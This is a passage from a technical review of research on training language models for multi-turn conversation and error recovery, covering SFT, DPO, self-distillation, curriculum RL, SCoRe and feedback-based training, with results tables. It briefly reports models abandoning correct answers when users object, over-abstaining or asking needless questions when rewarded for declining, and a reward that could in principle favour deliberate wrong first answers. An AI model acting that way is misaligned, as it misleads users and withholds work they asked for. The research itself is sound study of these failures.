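SFT had mixed effects. CodeLlama 34B fell from 28.2% to 17.1% after SFT, but it put its code in the wrong tags on every programming problem, probably because of its training data. Lemur 70B rose from 26.3% to 37.0%, and Vicuna 7B scored 12.6% against 9.7% for the Llama 2 model it came from. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two gained from SFT on real multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT. But Vicuna 13B was also trained on such conversations and did worse than its pretrained version. Stray backslashes in that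 data led the Vicuna models to write code that didn't run.

Wang and colleagues avoided concluding that RLHF in general harms multi-turn ability. Their comparison could not have isolated the effect of RLHF anyway, because their chat models had also gone through SFT.

### The same request with and without a conversation

In TurnWise, Graf and colleagues measure how much an earlier conversation changes a model's answer to a request that can be answered without it. The request comes from AlpacaEval, a set of single-turn instructions. It follows up to seven synthetic user messages on related subjects, with replies written by a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model being tested answers the request with and without the earlier conversation, and GPT-4.1 judges which answer is better.

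If the conversation made no difference, the reply written in the conversation would win about 50% of the time. GPT-5 Chat's in-conversation replies won only 40.2% of the time, so its answers were usually better when the request came alone. GPT-5.2 came closer to even at 47.6%, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%. Multi-turn preference data evidently don't guarantee a good score, since Meta collected such data for Llama 3.1, yet the 8B model scored 40.2% and the 70B model 36.5%.

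The test also compares the reply in the conversation with GPT-4's answer to the request alone. This second score corrects for the length of the replies, but the self-comparison doesn't, so a model that writes shorter replies later in a conversation will lose the self-comparison if the judge favours long ones. The two measures sometimes disagree. Against GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B won 18.7% of comparisons in conversation and 16.3% on single requests, so the conversation seemed to help it slightly. The 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat is more convincing because its score against GPT-4 also fell, from 88.5% to 83.5%.

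### Adding conversations to Olmo 3

Graf and colleagues make training conversations by putting invented turns before a real user's request. GPT-4.1 writes each of the earlier user messages independently of the others. Some paraphrase the request, as if the user were unhappy with the first answer and trying again, and others are questions about related subjects. The original request comes last, so a developer who already has a preferred and a rejected reply to it can keep both.

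If the original request is for a list of what to buy to paint a room, the user in the synthetic conversation might first ask how to choose a roller, then how to protect the floor, and finally ask for the list. This method doesn't need real users to talk to a model or simulated users to react to its replies. But because the user messages don't depend on the replies, the user never objects to a particular mistake or acts on a wrong answer.

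Graf and colleagues also used "self-talk", in which a language model generates the user's messages based on the conversation so far. These messages change earlier instructions, request an explanation or build on something in the reply. Both kinds of conversation had two to eight user messages.

They then trained Olmo 3 7B with and without the new conversations. Ettinger and colleagues had already put some synthetic conversations into Olmo 3's preference data, so the DPO baseline used only the single-turn part of that data. The first two scores in the table are the share of comparisons won by the model's reply in the conversation. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

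| Training | Against its own single-turn reply | Against GPT-4's single-turn reply | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT model | 30.1 | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| More SFT on 10,000 synthetic conversations | 42.9 | 24.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| DPO on single-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO with 10,000 conversations added | 41.2 | 39.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO with 20,000 conversations added, some from self-talk | 44.2 | 43.4 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

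With DPO, adding the 20,000 conversations raised the self-comparison score by 9.2 points and left the single-turn scores almost unchanged. This is the most direct support for the fourth premise, because both models started from the same SFT version and used the same algorithm. Even the model trained on the conversations scored below 50%, so it still usually gave a better answer when the request came alone.

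Further SFT on 10,000 conversations raised the self-comparison score by 12.8 points but lowered both single-turn test scores by about five points. The extra turns don't seem to be the reason for the drop. In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues cut the added conversations (a mixture that included self-talk) to one turn each, and SFT on this version also lowered the scores, to 73.0 on IFEval and 59.7 on MMLU. They suspect SFT is more sensitive than preference tuning to the quality of the model that writes the replies.

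The third row counts against the hypothesis. DPO on single-turn comparisons alone raised the self-comparison from 30.1 to 35.0 and narrowed the gap between AlpacaEval and the multi-turn score against GPT-4 from 13.9 points to 5.4. If single-turn preference data had caused the weakness, training on them should have made it worse. In Olmo 3, the weakness was already there after SFT, and the preference stage reduced it without removing it. One can still fault the preference data for not reducing it further, but that is a weaker claim than saying they caused it.

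### How much the extra turns contribute

The experiment with shortened conversations tests whether any added chat data would have helped, even without multiple turns. Each figure below is the model's self-comparison after training on 10,000 added conversations, each cut to a maximum number of user messages.

| Longest added conversation | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 1 user message | 40.2 | 38.9 |
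| 2 user messages | 43.5 | 41.6 |
| 4 user messages | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| 8 user messages | 41.9 | 40.9 |

Single-turn data produced most of the improvement. In SFT, it gave 10.1 of the 11.8 points gained from the full conversations, and in DPO it gave 3.9 of 5.9. The multi-turn versions did better in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.0 points, so the extra turns probably helped. But each score comes from a single run, and conversations of eight messages worked no better than conversations of two. The second result fits the earlier finding that models do worse when a task is split across as few as two turns.

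The extra turns look more useful on the other measure, the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn scores. This gap widened after DPO with the single-turn version, as the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 42.8 to 50.1 while its multi-turn score against GPT-4 rose only from 37.4 to 38.6. It widened much less with the multi-turn versions, mainly because they improved the single-turn score less. Graf and colleagues reasonably conclude that more chat data can't explain all of the improvement. Still, the 9.2-point gain overstates the effect of the extra turns, and there is no single-turn control for the 20,000 conversations that produced it.

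In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced single-turn preference data with multi-turn data instead of adding to it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 30,000 pairs, comparing requests with and without earlier turns. The multi-turn version scored 0.7 higher on the second-turn questions of MT-Bench, a test of short conversations, but no higher on single-turn tests. They call this gain marginal, but if it is on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, it isn't so small, because combining all their improvements to preference data raised the model's overall MT-Bench score by only 0.85.

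Neither experiment provides much evidence about recovery from errors. In TurnWise, a capable model wrote the earlier replies, and each request can be answered without them, so a wrong wall area in turn 1 would do no harm. Graf and colleagues also replaced the earlier replies with ones from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. No self-comparison score fell by more than two points, and in that ranking only the two best models swapped places. But the weaker replies answered different questions, so the model didn't have to find and correct mistakes in them.

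The new preference pairs might even make models more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objects. In some of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reply and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Blank and colleagues found that training Olmo 3 on pairs from these same two models made it more likely to give up correct answers in this way. Graf and colleagues didn't test for this, so a model could score higher on TurnWise and still have this problem.

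### Learning from its own single-message answers

The training method in *Found in Conversation* uses no preference comparisons. Models do much better when they get all the facts in one message, so a model's own single-message answers can serve as its training target when the facts arrive in pieces.

The first stage is SFT on arithmetic problems split into pieces. In the example replies, the model says it needs more information while facts are missing, and in later turns it may ask for a specific missing fact. The last reply is a correct answer that the same model wrote when it had all the facts in one message. GPT-4o splits the problems and GPT-4o-mini writes the requests for information, but neither supplies a solution.

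The second stage is self-distillation, in which a model learns to match its own predictions under better conditions. For the snowball problem from the earlier tests, it works like this:

1. The model in training (the student) receives the facts one message at a time and writes its own reply to each.
2. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) receives all the facts as a list in one message and writes an answer.
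3. Both models read the teacher's answer token by token, the student after its own conversation and the teacher after the list. At each position, each model gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

If *p_t* and *q_t* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at position *t* of an answer with *n* tokens, training minimises

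$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\Big[D(p_t\,\|\,m_t) + D(q_t\,\|\,m_t)\Big], \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t+q_t)$$

*D*(*p* ‖ *m*) is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*m*) over all possible tokens, and measures how far *p* is from the average *m*. Suppose only "five" and "three" are possible as the number of hours. If the teacher gives "five" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 40%, that position contributes about 0.15 to the total. It would contribute 0 if their probabilities were the same, and 0.69 if each gave a different number a probability of 100%.

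The student's earlier replies stay in its history, but this stage doesn't train them directly. It trains only the last reply, when both models have the same facts. The table gives accuracy on 103 arithmetic problems, with ten conversations per problem:

| Model | All facts in one message, before training | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
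| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

The two Llama models closed the gap on this test, while the other three models still fell five to seven points short. Llama 3.2 3B's result is less impressive than it looks because its accuracy with all the facts in one message dropped to 52.6% after training.

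Both the data and the algorithm changed here. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on the multi-turn examples alone raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Self-distillation reached 60.0% with stored replies in the middle of the conversation and 71.7% with the model's own replies there. Switching from stored to self-written replies added 11.7 points, slightly more than the 10.9 points from SFT on the multi-turn examples. This effect is larger than the one Gao and colleagues found with REFUEL, and it suggests that adding conversations to a dataset captures only part of the possible gain.

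Just telling the models to wait for all the facts helped OLMo 2 and Phi-4 but made the other three worse, with Llama 3.1 8B falling to 31.3%. Before training, that model also gave no answer in 22.2% of conversations, even after receiving every fact. Training cut this to 3.3%, so some of the improvement came from answering more often rather than more accurately.

The skill carried over to other tasks with a little extra training. After SFT on the final replies from 96 to 201 database problems, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries with the facts spread over several messages, close to the 65.4% it had scored with all the facts in one message. Similar training on 45 to 67 examples raised every model's score on commands for software tools. On that task, OLMo 2 and Phi-4 beat their original single-message scores, probably because the examples taught them the strict format the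 test requires.

The trained models mostly avoid early mistakes instead of repairing them. For example, a model that waits for all four wall measurements never has to correct a total based on two. In a small test of revision, the user stated false values and later corrected them. Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.5% of these problems, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes. This result is encouraging, but the user made the errors and pointed them out, so the model didn't have to find a mistake of its own.

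### Rewards for right answers and for waiting

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead changed what the model is rewarded for. They argue that rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess at each turn, so their method also rewards it for declining to answer when it doesn't yet have enough information.

During training, the model holds whole conversations, and its own replies become part of the history. In most conversations it receives all the facts, and a program gives its last reply a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the other 10%, the model never receives the last facts, and it gets a reward of 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain".

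The conversations get longer according to a curriculum, or planned order of difficulty. Training starts with complete problems in a single message and records the model's average reward. It then moves to problems split into two pieces, and adds another piece whenever the recent average reaches 80% of the original level. A model that averaged 0.9 on complete problems would need 0.72 to move on. After the model passes the five-piece stage, training mixes conversations of different lengths.

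Li and colleagues trained three Qwen models on arithmetic and programming problems, then tested them on those and on two other subjects, database queries and software tools. For comparison, they also fine-tuned two of the models on replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first score below is the share of single-message performance that a model kept when tasks were split across several messages, averaged over the four subjects. The second is how often the model detected that information was still missing.

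| Model and training | Performance kept | Recognised missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 62.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT on Gemini's replies | 62.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, curriculum | 75.1% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 54.6% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on Gemini's replies | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, curriculum | 76.4% | 67.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning on replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, made both models better at noticing missing facts but barely changed their performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a poor model to copy, since it performs much worse itself when tasks are given in pieces.

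After the curriculum, the models still lost about a quarter of their performance on average, and much more on some tasks. Qwen3-8B kept 94.3% of its performance on arithmetic but only 53.7% on commands for software tools, up slightly from 49.0% before the curriculum. The training problems included neither database queries nor software tools, yet the share kept on database queries rose from 60.6% to 81.4%, so unfamiliar subject matter can't fully explain the small gain on tool commands.

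The two methods improved Qwen2.5-7B almost equally on arithmetic. When problems were given in pieces, the curriculum raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 79.2%, and *Found in Conversation* raised it from 58.9% to 78.7%. One method used rewards and the other used the model's own single-message answers, but both trained the model on conversations containing its own replies. On software tools, the curriculum reached 49.3% and *Found in Conversation* reached 85.0%, though the latter had the advantage of a few dozen examples from that task.

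Further experiments on Qwen3-1.7B separate the effect of multi-turn practice from that of the reward:

| Conversations with facts withheld | Performance kept | Recognised missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Multi-turn training that rewarded only correct answers helped somewhat, but it made the model even less likely to detect missing facts. Withholding facts in a tenth of the conversations fixed this and improved performance further. When half the conversations rewarded abstaining, the model declined to answer so often that it performed far worse than before training. Preference data could cause a similar problem. If a developer added thousands of conversations in which the preferred reply always asks a question, the model might keep asking questions instead of writing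 the shopping list.

The order of training also mattered. With the same kinds of conversation and the same rewards, the model kept 71.9% of its performance with the curriculum and 63.2% without it. When the model could move on after reaching only 60% of its original reward, it kept 40.9%, less than with no extra training. The runs also differed in length, but the run without a curriculum was the shortest and still did much better than the one with the 60% threshold.

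## What changes when models are trained on their own mistakes

The training described so far mostly taught models to avoid an early mistake, for example by waiting until they had every measurement, but by turn 4 of the painting job the model has already made one. To find out whether a lack of practice explains poor recovery, researchers have to train a model to revise wrong answers and check whether it then revises them better.

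*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reports a test in which Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 500 competition mathematics problems twice. After each first attempt, whether it was right or wrong, the researchers sent the same message, which said that there might be an error and asked the model to correct any it found. Before any extra training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

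### Examples of repair that taught little repair

The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning on repairs, in which a wrong answer is followed by a correct one. Kumar and colleagues built two datasets of these. For STaR, they sampled pairs of attempts from the model and kept only those in which the second attempt corrected the first. For Pair-SFT, they took the model's wrong answers and added a correct answer to each as the second attempt. They also made versions that included pairs of correct answers, to discourage the model from changing correct answers.

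The last two columns of the table show the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected and the share of right first answers that it made wrong. Lee's tests used the same two measures.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right pairs added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
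| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right pairs added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Pair-SFT used only examples of wrong answers being corrected, yet it mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone and hardly raised the share of wrong answers it fixed. With pairs of right answers added to the data, the model stopped correcting anything. A shortage of corrections in the training data therefore can't be the whole problem.

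Kumar and colleagues found two reasons for the failure. The first was covariate shift. The wrong answers in the data came from the model before training, and during training the model got better at correcting those answers but worse at correcting the ones it now wrote. The second, which they call behavior collapse, was that the fine-tuned models learned to write a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no changes.

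The effect of covariate shift is clearest in a programming test. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems, then had it repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. They also tested how well it revised its own programs on a different set of problems.

| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Own wrong programs fixed | Own right programs spoiled | Own accuracy, first → second attempt |
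|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 53.7% → 56.7% |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 9.8% | 10.9% | 56.1% → 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% | 52.4% → 64.6% |

Pair-SFT was almost as good as reinforcement learning for repairing another model's programs, but it made Gemini worse at repairing its own. A developer who tested recovery only on other models' mistakes would have concluded that this training worked.

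### Rewarding the improvement

Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts deals with covariate shift, but it doesn't by itself prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't widen. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by repairing a bad first answer or by writing a good first answer and repeating it.

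SCoRe, their method, has two stages. The first rewards right second attempts while a strong penalty keeps the first attempts close to what the original model would write. The model thus goes on making its usual mistakes and has something to practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If *r₁* and *r₂* are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

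$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where *α* is a positive number, ideally above 1. Suppose *α* is 2. Counting the reward for the first attempt as well, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 3 = 3. Two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and spoiling a right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1.

With the bonus, a corrected mistake scores higher than a correct first answer, so training could in principle encourage wrong first answers. There is no sign that it did, because first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

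Before SCoRe training, revising its answers lowered Gemini's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 11.2 points. After training, revising raised it by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which Gemini did on 1.4% of all the problems instead of 15.8%. The rest came from correcting wrong answers on 5.8% of the problems instead of 4.6%, or six more out of 500, though it also had fewer wrong answers left to correct. The code results are better evidence of recovery, since the share of wrong programs it fixed nearly doubled.

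Leaving out the first stage cut the gain on mathematics from 4.4 points to 2.2, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6. Each difference amounts to about ten problems. Training on two attempts rather than one made a larger difference. After reinforcement learning on single answers, the model had the most accurate first attempts, at 61.8%, but lost 2.4 points when it revised them.

Revision also improved accuracy more than sampling additional independent answers from the same model. With 32 answers per problem, taking the most common independent answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half the answers as first attempts and the other half as revisions raised it by 10.5 points.

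For preference data, SCoRe suggests checking how many histories contain errors and which model wrote them, as well as counting repairs. In a comparison at turn 4, both candidates share a fixed history, so the model can't gain by writing a better turn 1, which removes one cause of collapse. But if nearly all the histories are sound, the preferred reply will nearly always keep the earlier answer, and the model could learn never to reconsider an answer. If the histories come from another model, the model being trained may learn to repair mistakes that it doesn't make.

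### When supervised training does work

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), on which Kumar also worked, reports large gains from RISE, a form of supervised training that starts from the current model's own failed attempts. For each failed attempt, RISE gets a better answer from a stronger model or takes the best of 16 new tries by the same model. It then trains the model to give the better answer after the failed one, with more weight on answers that earn a higher reward. The process can repeat with new attempts by the improved model.

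The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In the last two columns, the model's final answer is the most common of five. Those five are a first answer and four revisions in one column, and independent answers in the other.

| Model | Source of better answers | First attempt | Five in sequence | Five independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | – | 10.5% | 11.1% | 22.8% |
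| Llama 2 7B, two rounds | Stronger model | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | – | 33.7% | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Mistral 7B, one round | Stronger model | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| Mistral 7B, one round | Itself | 36.8% | 39.5% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | – | 45.3% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, one round | Itself | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |

Revising beat answering afresh when a stronger model helped, but without that help the results were close to what Kumar and colleagues found. After training, Llama 3 gained 8.2 points from revising, compared with 7.2 before, and Mistral gained less than it had before. Both would have done better with five independent answers. Qu and colleagues attribute this to having enough computing power for only one round.

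The stronger model's answers explain only part of the improvement. When Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the same answers without the failed attempts, revising raised its accuracy only from 27.4% to 34.0%. They also found that training on improvements to the model's own attempts worked better than training on expert data alone.

Two features of the test made revision easier than in Kumar's experiments. The model was told in the prompt that its previous answer was wrong, and with the vote, one spoiled answer couldn't change the result if the other attempts agreed. RISE therefore doesn't contradict the failure of Pair-SFT. It suggests that supervised training can teach revision when the mistakes are the model's own, the training data are updated as the model changes, and a more capable source supplies the corrections.

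### Being told to try again

In the painting job, a user who objects to 22.5 gives the model a sign that its answer is wrong, which SCoRe does not provide. Some models make very little use of such signs. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* measured how many different answers models gave over several turns, before and after reinforcement learning on single answers.

| Model size | Training algorithm | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
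|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| 1.5B | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 7B | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 32B | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |

In a separate experiment with a model the researchers trained themselves, the model gave the same wrong answer every time on about 70% of the problems it failed five times in a row.

The paper offers a simple explanation. If a model ignores the feedback and draws each answer from the same distribution, the chance that two answers match is

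$$P(\text{repeat}) = \sum_y q(y)^2$$

where *q*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*. A model that gives 22.5 half the time and 45 the other half repeats itself 50% of the time. If training raises the probability of 22.5 to 90%, it repeats itself 82% of the time. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few answers, so repetition follows unless the model also learns to use the history. This failure needs no defect in the preference data.

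To address this, training continued the conversation after each wrong answer with a message such as "Try again", for up to five turns. Later right answers received smaller rewards, and repeated answers were penalized. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B got the right answer within five attempts after training on mathematics.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained with "try again" |
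|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 7.8% | 19.5% | 26.6% |
| MMLU | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 42.2% | 48.3% | 60.9% |

The MMLU result is weaker than it looks because the questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would always succeed by the fourth attempt. Elimination is much harder on the first two tests, which have no list of options. Not every model benefited on every test. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.1% on MMLU-Pro before training, 52.3% after training on single answers and 58.8% after training with "try again". The experiments covered only small models.

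A similar experiment gives a cleaner estimate of how much one objection improves accuracy. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 mathematics questions, allowing between one and five attempts at each. On five tests, a second attempt raised the model's average accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%. When the model was trained the same way but with only one attempt per question, a second attempt raised accuracy only from 42.3% to 43.2%.

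Chung and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, without a special first stage or a bonus for improvement. They explain that SCoRe needs both because its model isn't told whether its first answer was right, so repeating that answer is often the safe choice. In their own setup, the model makes a second attempt only after a wrong answer, so repeating it earns no reward.

This makes training simpler, but every objection in these conversations is justified, so the model never practises defending a right answer. Neither experiment measured how often the trained models abandoned right answers after an unjustified objection. SCoRe uses the same fixed message after right and wrong answers, and its bonus penalises needless changes, so it trains the model both to correct wrong answers and to keep right ones.

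A model's score may rise over several attempts even if the model hasn't used the feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared outside feedback, the model's own feedback and plain requests to revise. The model's own feedback helped little more than plain requests to revise, while feedback from the strongest outside models helped considerably more. Across many pairings of models, the gains depended more on the model receiving the feedback than on the one giving it. These results support training models to use feedback, but studies of recovery also need a comparison with repeated attempts without feedback.

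### Learning from comments on a wrong answer

A user who writes "You've counted only two of the walls" tells the model where it went wrong, which "Try again" doesn't do. Research from 2026 uses such specific comments as training material.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a large Qwen model criticise answers by Llama 3.1 8B, which then tried again. They wanted better first answers, since users would rather not point out mistakes. In one method, Llama learned to give its corrected answer directly in response to the original question. In the painting job, this training would make the answer 45 more likely at turn 1. In the other method, Llama also learned to predict the critic's comments on its answers.

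The scores below are for first answers, with no comments available during the test. The puzzles involve people who always lie or always tell the truth. Another language model graded the stories from 1 to 10.

| Training | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, two answers with comments | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.4 |
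| Learning from corrected answers | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.8 |
| Learning to predict comments | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with comments improved second answers, but on these tests it made first answers no better than reinforcement learning on single answers without comments did. Preventing a mistake and repairing it seem to need different training signals, even when both signals come from the same conversation. The method that learns from corrected answers resembles Meta's use of edited replies for Llama 3, which also replaced the mistake with the correction instead of adding the correction after it.

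Learning to predict comments also helped with repair. At test time the model could write its own criticism and revise its answer, and it improved for a few rounds before levelling off. Reinforcement learning on the self-criticism alone helped little on the mathematics problems.

When Song and colleagues replaced the comments with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, learning from corrected answers worked less well. *MulFeRL* (2026) found that bad comments can be worse than a bare verdict. Qwen3-4B averaged 67.2% over eight tests when trained with only a right-or-wrong signal, 63.9% with comments that gave the wrong verdict, and 64.7% with comments whose explanations were corrupted. Labellers who miss errors could therefore do more damage by writing comments than by choosing between replies.

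### Corrected mistakes in pretraining

All these methods start with a finished or nearly finished model. *Physics of Language Models* tests whether corrections help more if they are in the pretraining text. The researchers generated artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others, and used a program to solve them all. They trained small models on only these problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

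The typical mistake on these problems is to start calculating a quantity before the values it depends on are known. The researchers planted this mistake in the training solutions. Before each step, with a fixed probability, they inserted a quantity that the model couldn't calculate yet, followed by a marker for going back. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so models whose data contained more planted mistakes were trained on fewer problems.

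| Chance of a planted mistake | Average accuracy, all tests | Accuracy on one of the hardest sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

The hardest problems in this set took 23 operations, although the training problems took at most 15. More mistakes in the training text meant better results throughout this range, and excluding the mistakes from the loss made little difference.

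A model can train on many mistakes without learning to make them, because each particular mistake can still be rarer than each right continuation. Suppose a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones, and half the training examples go wrong. Each right continuation then appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation still picks a right one. A model trained with a 20% chance of planted mistakes went back to correct itself fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

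Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Even in models trained only on perfect solutions, internal activations indicated when a step was premature. Using this signal to delete the step and try again at random raised accuracy on a similarly hard set only from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on mistakes followed by their corrections raised it to about 95%.

Adding the corrections after pretraining was less successful. The researchers took a model pretrained on perfect solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Accuracy didn't improve much, and it fell when the fewest parameters were added. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, but it took about as much data as the original pretraining.

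The experiment is better evidence that corrections are useful training material than that they must come early. If chat models did need them early, preference data would be neither the cause of poor error recovery nor the cure. But ordinary pretraining text already contains some corrections, and SCoRe improved revision in a model pretrained on such text. Tsui's fine-tuning on reasoning traces also reduced one model's blind spot with only a few thousand examples.

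The experiment also suggests that training mistakes don't always have to come from the model itself. A program inserted these errors, yet they taught recovery well, probably because they were the same kind the models made. Another version, which inserted a later step from the same solution as a fake mistake, worked nearly as well. In open conversation, nobody can list a model's typical errors so neatly, so it is safer to sample them from the model itself.

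### From checkable answers to open conversation

Nearly all training on a model's own mistakes depends on a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. No such program exists for most conversations, so the value of this training for chat depends on whether the skill of correcting errors carries over.

What models learn from training on their own mistakes seems to carry over to other conversations about checkable tasks. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B on mathematical dialogues in which a teacher corrected its mistakes. The researchers then tested the model on the arithmetic problems from Laban and colleagues' test, where the user supplies facts one at a time and never corrects anything.

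| Training | All facts in one message | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, single answers | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| SFT on dialogues | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues | 94.1% | 69.9% |

Practice with corrections helped the model take in new information, although most of the gap remained. The paper also reports some transfer to programming. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found a similar pattern in subjects the model wasn't trained on. Reinforcement learning with a teacher's feedback improved later turns, while reinforcement learning on single answers barely helped.

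*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on conversations about grade-school problems, then tested it a little further from mathematics, on tasks including summarising documents. It describes the results as promising. For comparison, it also built DPO pairs of the kind that are missing under the hypothesis. Each pair had a multi-turn conversation as its history, the model's own wrong answer as the rejected reply, and a correct answer to the single-message version as the preferred reply. The paper reports better results from its reinforcement learning method, so even well-chosen preference pairs may not be the most effective remedy.

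Summaries can still be checked against source documents. Story writing, which Song and colleagues tested, is more open-ended, but they trained their model directly on stories, so their results don't show that learning to revise sums improves revision in other tasks. None of these experiments tests whether a model that has learned to correct its arithmetic will return, unprompted, to bad advice it gave three turns earlier.

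Developers could avoid the need for transfer by training models directly on open conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the users' follow-up messages in WildChat. The method recomputes the model's probabilities for an earlier reply with the user's next message included, then trains the model to move its original probabilities towards the new ones. If a user wrote that the paint had run out halfway through the job, the model would probably give "two tins" a lower probability with that message included, and training would make that answer less likely in future. The paper reports gains on standard tests of alignment and instruction following with no loss of other abilities.

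This method needs no answer key or labeller, and real users supply the objections. But some objections are wrong. If a user objected to a correct answer of 45, a model that tends to defer to users would assign 45 a lower probability on rereading. Training could then teach the model to give the wrong area in its first answer, before any user objects.
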